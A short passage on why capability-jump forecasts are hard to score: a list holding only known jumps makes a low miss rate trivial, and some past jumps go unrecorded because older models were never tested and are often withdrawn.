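A low miss rate is also easy to achieve on a list that contains only known jumps, since a rule that always predicts a jump never misses one. Some jumps go unrecorded because nobody had a test for the ability while the earlier models were in use. Testers can sometimes run a new test on those models if the weights are still available, but companies withdraw many commercial models when they release the successors.
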